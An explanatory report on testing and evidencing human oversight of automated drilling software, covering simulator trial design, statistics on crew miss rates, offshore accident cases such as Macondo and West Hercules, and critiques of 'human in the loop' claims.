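Mica Endsley, whose work Havtil summarises in its 2020 report, says that a test of the design of a system's screens and controls must include normal operation and failures, use a representative group of people who did not help develop the system, and measure performance objectively. Drillers who helped design the screen are the wrong people to test it, because they already know what each message means.

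The crew should otherwise match the one on the rig. If the remote engineer normally watches eight wells, the trial should include the other seven. Some shifts should have a replacement driller. The company should also display the usual performance targets, so drillers feel the same pressure to keep going as on the rig.

Tests of the crew and the system together need long quiet periods. Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2023) propose a suitable design for a refinery in *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation*. A person supervises the water level in a simulated boiler while the automation works well enough to earn their trust. The level then falls without an alarm, but the display still shows the correct level, so an attentive person has a fair chance of noticing. Ramos and colleagues chose a simple simulator because it is cheaper and easier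 to adjust than a full control room. A drilling company could use this kind of simulator to compare early screen designs, then move to a realistic cabin before approving the system.

Faults also have to be hard to predict. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers in a simulator supervised a car that gave no warning when it failed to detect a motorcyclist. Only one of the motorcyclists was on a collision course, and the researchers varied the vehicles' positions between trials so drivers could not learn where the danger would be. On a simulated well, some increases in returning flow should likewise be harmless. Some full 12-hour shifts should contain no fault, while others should have one after the sixth hour, when Lobdell and Khatun saw the longest stares.

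Training simulators already include many suitable faults. Nabors' simulator can reproduce 70 equipment faults, as well as kicks and other well problems, and can replay situations from real rigs, according to Drilling Contractor's *Nabors adds scenario-based simulator exercises to training program for new drillers*. Drillers in a training exercise know there is a fault to find, but the crew in a trial should know only that faults may occur during some shifts.

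The faults below would test different parts of oversight. The responses are examples, and the operating company and contractor would have to agree on the actual responses before the trial.

| Fault | Evidence the crew can find | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor: the flow meter freezes at a normal value | Mud tank level rises; the flow reading stops varying | Stop drilling and check for flow with the pumps off; close the well if it flows |
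| Wrong model: the software still uses the old mud weight | Mud report shows the new weight; pump pressure differs from the prediction | Reduce the pump rate and correct the mud weight |
| Conflicting advice: one program recommends faster pumping and another slower | The two programs show different pressures | Do not increase the pump rate; check a gauge near the bit |
| Silent failure: the kick detector stops without an error message | Returning flow and tank level rise, with no alarm | Close the well |

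### Measuring the crew's response

Five measures cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Faults noticed:** the share that someone identifies before harm occurs
- **Time to notice:** the time from the first visible evidence until someone mentions the fault or acts on it
- **Time to a correct action:** the time until the crew takes an action on the agreed list
- **Needless interventions:** how often the crew stops or overrides software that is working properly
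- **Match with operator intent:** whether the final action follows the company's stated priorities

Response time should be measured from when evidence of the fault becomes visible. A gauge may drift for 20 minutes before anyone could distinguish the error from normal variation, and counting those minutes would make an alert crew look slow. Researchers must also include the crews that never notice the fault. If nine crews respond in two minutes and the tenth never responds, reporting only the two-minute average leaves out the most important result.

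Eye tracking can help to show whether a driller who missed a rising tank level never looked at it or looked without understanding it. A more prominent display may help in the first case, while the second probably calls for a better explanation or more training. According to Havtil, a study of drilling accidents by Sneddon and colleagues linked 67% to failures to perceive what was happening, 20% to failures to understand it and 13% to failures to anticipate what came next.

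To judge whether the crew acted in time, engineers can run the same fault with nobody intervening and measure how long it takes to cause harm:

safety margin = time until harm − time until the correct action takes effect

Counting needless interventions prevents a crew from scoring perfectly by stopping the software at every flicker. These interventions can also cause harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In its most demanding form, people and AI together perform better than either alone. Suppose the software alone would cause harm in 30 of 100 test shifts. The crew prevents 24 of these cases but causes four others by stopping the pumps unnecessarily:

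30 − 24 + 4 = 10 shifts with harm

Supervision has removed two-thirds of the harm. But if the same crews have only eight harmful shifts when drilling by hand, the company would be safer without the software. The trial therefore needs to compare supervised software with manual drilling as well as with unsupervised software.

Operator intent is the hardest measure to score. Suppose the company ranks avoiding a fracture above finishing on time, but when two programs disagree about the pressure, the driller follows the one that permits faster pumping. If the rock happens to hold, a score based on the outcome would reward the driller for being lucky, even though the action went against the company's priorities. Two assessors should instead judge the action by what the crew could have known at the time, without being told how the well turned out. If the assessors cannot agree on what the written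 priorities require, the company needs to clarify them before it can fault the driller.

### How many trials are enough

A trial with no missed faults does not prove that crews never miss them. If the trials are independent, the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

If crews catch the fault in all 30 trials, the highest plausible miss rate is about 10%. Crews that miss one fault in ten would still have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. With 300 trials and no misses, the highest plausible rate falls to about 1%. On a fleet with 50 serious faults a year, this would lower the plausible maximum from five missed faults a year to one every two years. A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

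Safety standards used in Norway allow credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk when a person has to activate a barrier. Thirty trials without a miss would roughly support that credit, but only for the faults and conditions tested. If a company divides 32 trials equally among the four faults in the table, each fault gets eight. Eight trials of a silent failure without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 31% for that fault.

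Repeated trials with one crew are not independent, because the same people bring the same knowledge and habits to each one. After the first fault, they also start looking for another. Suppose one crew in five does not understand how the kick detector can fail and always misses that fault, while the others always catch it. The true miss rate is 20%, but the chance of a perfect result depends on how the company spreads its 30 trials:

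| Trials | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|
| One crew, 30 times | 80% |
| Three crews, 10 times each | 51% |
| Thirty crews, once each | 0.1% |

Statisticians can allow for less extreme similarities with an approximate formula:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (trials per crew − 1) × similarity]

The similarity between a crew's results ranges from 0, when one result doesn't help predict the next, to 1, when all the results are the same. If three crews do ten trials each and the similarity is 0.3, the 30 trials provide only about as much information as eight independent ones. Different crews may also share a trainer or a misleading manual, so even 30 crews from one contractor may not be fully independent.

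Few companies could test 300 separate crews, which would take 3,600 hours of simulator time at one 12-hour shift each. Companies could pool their results if they used the same faults and measures. They should report the results for each crew's first fault separately, because that fault comes closest to a real surprise. Where missing a single fault could lead to a blowout, adding an independent barrier is more practical than trying to prove that crews almost never miss one.

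### When to test again

A test result applies to the combination of software, well and people tested. DNV's *HIL testing of marine systems* recommends retesting installed systems after updating software or connecting new systems or components, such as sensors. Engineers can run these software tests on every new version. The company should repeat the crew trial when an update changes the warnings, the effect of a command or the way control passes to the driller.

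An update that only makes the software more reliable may lead crews to check it less. That change in habits could take months, so a trial on the day of installation would miss it. The company should test some crews again after they have worked with the new version for a while.

Different rock can invalidate a trial result even if the software and crew stay the same. Suppose the slowest crew in the trial took four minutes to act on a fault that would have caused harm after six. If the next well has a narrower pressure window, so that the same fault would cause harm after three minutes, that crew would act too late. Engineers can check for this by running the fault on a model of the new well before deciding whether to bring crews back to the simulator.

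New crews need their own trials if their training or experience differs from that of the people already tested. When a new supplier's program replaces an old one, the combined software needs testing first, to find faults that pass from one system to another. Crews then need trials in which the programs give conflicting advice, because they may have learned which of the old programs to trust but have no such experience with the replacement.

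## What accidents and field results show

In simulator tests, a company chooses the faults and can count how many its crews miss. The record from real wells is more skewed, because accident investigations cover cases in which supervision failed, while the performance figures that companies publish come mostly from successful wells.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was preparing to seal BP's Macondo well and leave it to be completed later. People, not software, made the important decisions that evening.

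They first had to find out whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the reservoir. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the reservoir. If the cement seals, nothing flows in and the pressure stays at zero. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, the drill pipe instead showed about 1,400 pounds per square inch, while the kill line, a second pipe into the same well, showed no flow. The two readings should have agreed, but the crew and BP's well site leaders trusted the kill line and attributed the drill pipe pressure to heavy mud pressing down on the closed preventer. By about 8 p.m. they had judged the test a success. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council later concluded that the crew would probably have discovered the connection to the reservoir if they had tried to release the drill pipe pressure at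 the end.

The crew had seen the warning but misunderstood it. Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *'Everything was fine'*, sorted the investigators' accounts of the test into what the crew noticed, how they interpreted it and what they expected next. A different pressure test had gone well that morning, so the crew expected this one to pass. The meeting before the test apparently gave them no procedure for a failure. The job was six weeks behind schedule, and one supervisor, Jason Anderson, was about to move to a more senior post. It is uncertain how much each factor mattered, because several of the people involved died and the researchers had to infer what they were thinking from other people's accounts.

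After the test, the crew kept replacing mud with seawater, which lowered the pressure further, and the well began to flow. At about 9:08 p.m. they stopped the pumps for a routine check. The drill pipe pressure rose by roughly 250 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed level or fallen, but nobody acted on it. At 9:20 Randy Ezell, the crew's senior supervisor, checked on the test by phone, relying on the word of Anderson, who had already accepted the result. The title of the paper by Roberts and colleagues comes from Ezell's testimony about that call.

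The kick lasted about 45 minutes before anyone offshore or onshore recognised it. By then gas was above the blowout preventer. The crew closed part of the preventer and sent the flow to a separator that could not handle it, and the first explosion came at about 9:49. The preventer failed to seal the well, and the crew's later attempt at an emergency disconnection also failed.

Macondo is a strong argument for automatic checks. With good measurements, a program could have compared the pressures in the two pipes, rejected the test and detected the flow within minutes, however late the job was running. But the returning fluid bypassed some of the flow instruments, and the crew had to calculate volumes by hand. Software that relied on those instruments might also have missed the kick. If it had raised an alarm, the people judging it might have dismissed it because they already had an explanation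 for strange pressures. It might have helped more to have a fixed rule that the test fails if two pressures that should match do not.

BP, the operating company at Macondo, had its own people on the rig, but their presence did not protect its interests. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean both had policies for managing risk, but neither took effective responsibility for applying them there. In its report, quoted in *Missing focus on human factors* (2018), the Board urged the industry to manage human factors systematically instead of correcting individual errors after each accident.

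The crew also did not know about a near miss four months earlier, when people on a Transocean rig in the North Sea misread the signs of a kick. According to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, the UK authorities kept the report on that incident confidential, and Transocean's advisory notes never reached Deepwater Horizon. The presidential commission thought events might have gone very differently if the crew had known about the near miss and trained on its lessons.

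### Nine cases in the SINTEF review

*Automation and autonomous systems*, SINTEF's study for Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, reviews nine accident cases. Four are from drilling, including Macondo, and five are from outside it, including the Boeing 737 Max crashes. The full text, which Havtil published in Norwegian, describes the other three drilling cases, each with a different failure in the interaction between people and automated equipment.

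During managed pressure drilling on the Mærsk Gallant, a sensor began to read too high, so the automatic system opened the choke to lower the pressure. The real pressure fell too far, and about 12 cubic metres of fluid entered the well, roughly 15 times the five-barrel gain that typically triggers Safe Influx's shut-in system. The driller noticed unusual torque and falling pressure at the pumps and near the bit, and closed a preventer, but it leaked. The crew on the drill floor then decided to keep certain valves closed, but the person at the pressure control equipment did not get the message and opened one by hand. The driller regained control by closing another preventer.

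In this case a person caught the software's mistake, using measurements that did not depend on the faulty sensor. Bad equipment and poor communication then hampered the recovery. The software could have detected the fault itself, because three sensors in the pressure control equipment had disagreed, but the disagreement did not set off an alarm.

In January 2019 an automatic system on the floating rig West Hercules disconnected the riser unnecessarily. The system was designed to release the riser if the rig moved so far that the angle of a joint passed six degrees. The sea was calm, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, but a wrongly fitted valve sent the signal to disconnect. A ram in the blowout preventer then closed automatically but failed to cut the drill string because a thick drill collar was in the way. Casing and a cement plug already sealed the well, so only seawater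 escaped.

Nobody on the rig had a chance to veto the disconnection. Many people did not know that the ram would close in this situation, because they had set the preventer's controls to a mode that was not supposed to close it. An internal company record from 2012 contained a request for a risk assessment and user involvement, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had followed it up.

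A blowout and fire at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers in the driller's cabin in January 2018. Drillers on both the day and night shifts had switched off the alarm system, which did not adapt to different operations, such as drilling and pulling out the drill string, and gave many false alarms. The crew had also set up the equipment in an unusual way, which made the readings confusing. They did not notice a mismatch between the mud going into the well and the mud coming out.

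The SINTEF researchers found recurring problems in the nine cases: poor situation awareness, weak cooperation between groups in different places, badly designed equipment and alarms, and inadequate training. Companies also failed to report faults in automated systems, which led people to trust those systems too much.

The researchers also criticized the investigations. Those run by companies often lacked human factors expertise, and few examined how a system's design had contributed. The West Hercules investigation, for example, did not explain how it was possible to fit the valve wrongly. The researchers recommend asking why an action made sense to the person at the time, as well as what the person did wrong.

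None of the four drilling cases involved software that chose its own way to drill, so they provide no direct evidence about how well people supervise such software. They also cannot show how often supervision works, because a driller who corrects a bad command before it does harm seldom appears in an investigation. Moltubakk, Bertheussen and colleagues (2025) note that most research on complex systems concentrates on failures and accidents.

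### Newer incidents and missing reports

A serious incident in September 2025 adds little about drilling software because the investigation's findings concern barriers and information. The rig Deepsea Bollsta was plugging a well at Norway's Troll field when gas reached the drill floor. Havtil's *Equinor Deepsea Bollsta investigation of well control incident* found 12 breaches of the regulations. The crew had cut the casing without working well control barriers, the companies had used unqualified technology to assess barriers, and nobody had used the differential pressure data. The driller's cabin was also too noisy during the response.

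People and automatic equipment worked together better after the gas had escaped. According to *NORWAY*, a news item from JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency responders, gas detectors automatically disconnected possible ignition sources. The crew activated the blowout preventer, which sealed the well after 71 seconds.

Other incidents with automated drilling may never become public, or even reach the company's own records. Ottermo, Wille and colleagues interviewed 37 people from oil companies, drilling companies and suppliers for *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (2021). The companies recorded downtime most systematically. They also recorded some overrides, such as when a failed sensor forced the crew to bypass a system that prevents collisions between machines. But when crews overrode or stopped using a function because it kept causing stoppages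 and error messages, they rarely or never reported it.

Some suppliers keep "intervention statistics", but these count the times the software intervened to prevent a problem. One supplier recorded up to 300 such interventions between January and April 2021. An operating company could easily mistake these software interventions for evidence of human oversight. Some companies passed on information about manual corrections only by word of mouth.

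Records can be improved without giving drillers much more work. Some rigs have a drilling recorder that stores measurements, commands, screens and alarms, and drillers can press a button to mark anything unexpected. The system emails the people responsible, but Ottermo and colleagues found no formal requirement for them to follow up. Interviewees worried that extra reporting would distract drillers, which is a good reason to log overrides automatically and ask for an explanation after the operation.

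### What the performance figures measure

Published field results are much more encouraging than the accident reports. DigiWells presents two from NORCE. The first is for a system that warns of trouble early by comparing measurements from the well with a simulation. Companies have used it for about ten years on more than 1,000 North Sea wells, and 9% of those wells needed a technical sidetrack "instead of 30%". A technical sidetrack is a new branch drilled around a section lost to a problem such as stuck pipe. In the second result, NORCE's autonomous system drilled 500 metres on a full-scale rig.

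The other results concern time. JPT's *Drilling Automation Is the Future, But ExxonMobil Finds Gaps To Fill* reports that automated pipe handling cut ExxonMobil's median connection time by 20% at one location. An automated control system saved up to 10% of rig time per well in the North Sea, according to JPT's *Drilling Automation Saves Rig Time and Safeguards Against Human Error*. Halliburton and Eni reported that drilling efficiency improved by more than 15% on the Eni well off Indonesia, in an announcement carried by World Oil.

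| Result | Source's interest | Comparison | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORCE, 9% sidetracks | NORCE developed the system and sold it through the firm Sekal | 30%, without details of the wells behind that figure | No count given |
| NORCE, 500 metres | NORCE built the system | None | No count given |
| ExxonMobil, connections | ExxonMobil ran the programme and was expanding it from three rigs to nine | Earlier median at one location, without details | No count given |
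| North Sea rig | The paper set out to explain the system's savings | More cautious conventional operations | The figure measures only time |
| Halliburton and Eni | Halliburton sells the system; Eni was its customer | No baseline given | No count given |

The sidetrack figure is the most relevant to oversight because the system warned people, who then had to act. If it prevented 21 sidetracks in every 100 wells, supervision supported by good software has been very valuable. With 1,000 wells, chance would move the 9% by only about two percentage points either way.

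The weakness is the comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of difficult wells need a technical sidetrack but only 10% of easy ones do. If two-thirds of the comparison wells were difficult and only a tenth of the monitored wells were, the rates without any monitoring would be:

comparison wells: (2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 30%

monitored wells: (1/10 × 40%) + (9/10 × 10%) = 13%

If companies bought the system mainly for easier wells, most of the improvement would come from the choice of wells. The results could equally understate the system's benefit if companies bought it mainly for their hardest wells. Comparing similar wells from the same companies and years would help settle this. NORCE could also publish how many warnings were correct and how often the crew acted on them.

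The 500-metre trial shows that autonomous drilling can work on real machinery, which is a clear advance on a simulated rig. But it is too short to establish reliability. Even if nobody had needed to step in, and problems occur at a steady random rate, the result would still be compatible at 95% confidence with one problem every 167 metres:

500 ÷ 3 = about 167 metres

In its account, ExxonMobil is unusually open about what automation did not improve. The rate of penetration had not increased, partly because earlier work had already removed many of the limits on speed. Excessive vibration still occurred under both digital and human control. A faster median connection may also leave rare, expensive problems unchanged. If every connection took eight minutes instead of ten, a well with 100 connections would save 3.3 hours. One stuck pipe that took 60 hours to free would cancel the time saved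 on 18 such wells.

The same account contains a rare published example of people catching an automation fault in the field. ExxonMobil's staff saw that the control system was not responding to data from the bit. The company that built the system did not understand the code another company used to send that data. JPT does not report how long the fault lasted or whether the driller was the one who noticed it.

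The 10% saving on the North Sea rig is an upper figure, not an average. Part of it came from running closer to the well's current limits than conventional drilling would have. JPT also credits the crew's efforts to improve the work, so the software does not account for the whole saving. For Eni's well, "drilling efficiency" could mean several things, and an exploration well may have no nearby well to compare it with.

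### Faster, on plan and corrected

Readers can confuse three separate claims when they interpret these figures. The first is that the well was drilled faster, which a company can show by timing the work and making a fair comparison. ExxonMobil's connection times and the North Sea savings are evidence for this claim.

To support the second claim, that the software followed the plan, a company needs to compare the planned settings, limits and well path with what happened. Halliburton and Eni's statement that they maintained pressure control throughout is closer to this claim than their efficiency figure is. But software can follow a bad plan perfectly. With the generated plan described earlier, which specified mud that was too light, software could have met every set-point until the well kicked.

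The third claim, that people corrected the software or the plan when either was wrong, is the one that matters most for human oversight. It requires a different measurement:

correction rate = errors that people corrected in time ÷ all errors that needed correction

A count of interventions doesn't show how well a crew oversees the software unless the number of errors is also known. Suppose the software on rig A makes two serious errors and the crew corrects both, while on rig B it makes 20 and the crew corrects 10. Rig B has five times as many interventions, but its crew corrected only half the errors. A rig with no interventions may have had software that made no serious errors or a crew that missed them.

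Errors that nobody corrected are hard to find. Engineers could take a random sample of shifts from the drilling recorder, look for wrong commands and check whether the crew responded. This would take longer than reporting the time saved, but none of the five results above can replace it.

### The charge of false reassurance

Without evidence of this kind, a company may be claiming more about its supervisors than it knows. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They argue that companies and writers use it to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does or whether that helps. They cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Such policies can let an organisation adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the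 harm.

In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, also described in the SINTEF review for Havtil, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The crash shows how little supervising a person responsible for it may do. A drilling company could likewise list the driller as a barrier in its risk analysis without ever testing whether drillers notice the fault they are supposed to catch.

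Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. If this holds on rigs, drillers' adjustments to good software may do more harm as the software improves.

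However, that review was not about drilling. Average performance is also a poor measure of a supervisor who is useful mainly in rare emergencies, because a driller who prevents one blowout is worth having even if they slightly slow a hundred wells.

Part of the criticism also applies less to a driller than to other supervisors. Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists when sensors send data to a controller, the controller moves a machine, and a person can monitor and adjust the process. A driller who changes a pump rate and sees the pressure respond is in such a loop, unlike a manager who signs a plan from a language model. In both cases, the company should still be able to explain what difference the person makes and give evidence for it.

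### Meaningful human control

Supporters of human control agree that having a person present is not enough. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define meaningful human control as people's ability to control a whole system of humans, technology and organisation so that it avoids accidents, within the limits of what people can do. They prefer this term to "human oversight", which they associate with the EU AI Act's focus on designing systems that people can monitor and interrupt. Johnsen also led the SINTEF study, so the two works do not support the idea independently.

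Under this concept, designers and managers share responsibility with drillers for making control possible. Designers have to analyse the tasks, keep alarms manageable and let people understand the situation at a glance. Managers have to control workload, prepare crews for boredom as well as emergencies, and investigate accidents without stopping at "human error". Johnsen and Park rank safety measures from most to least effective, as they tend to work in practice: removing the hazard, substituting a safer method, engineering controls such as alarms, procedures and training, and protective equipment. A company that relies mainly on telling the driller to watch the screen is therefore using one of the weaker measures.

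Johnsen and Park observe that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act correctly. The crew at Macondo had longer than that, because the kick lasted about 45 minutes, but they misunderstood the well. On West Hercules, the automatic disconnection left no time for a person to intervene. More training in interpreting pressures might have helped at Macondo, but West Hercules needed a better valve design and testing before use.

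The evidence for meaningful human control is still indirect. Johnsen and Park draw on accidents, interviews and good practice in aviation, but do not compare rigs that meet their conditions with rigs that do not. The reasoning may also become circular if every accident counts as proof that control was not meaningful. A company can avoid this by setting conditions beforehand, such as how many minutes the driller will have to respond and which independent measurement will reveal a fault, and then checking them on the rig.

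Even then, the definition covers only part of operator intent, because it is limited to accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment. Software could drill a safe well that is crooked or misses the best part of the reservoir, and the definition would not count either mistake. The operating company would also need to count how often people corrected such mistakes.
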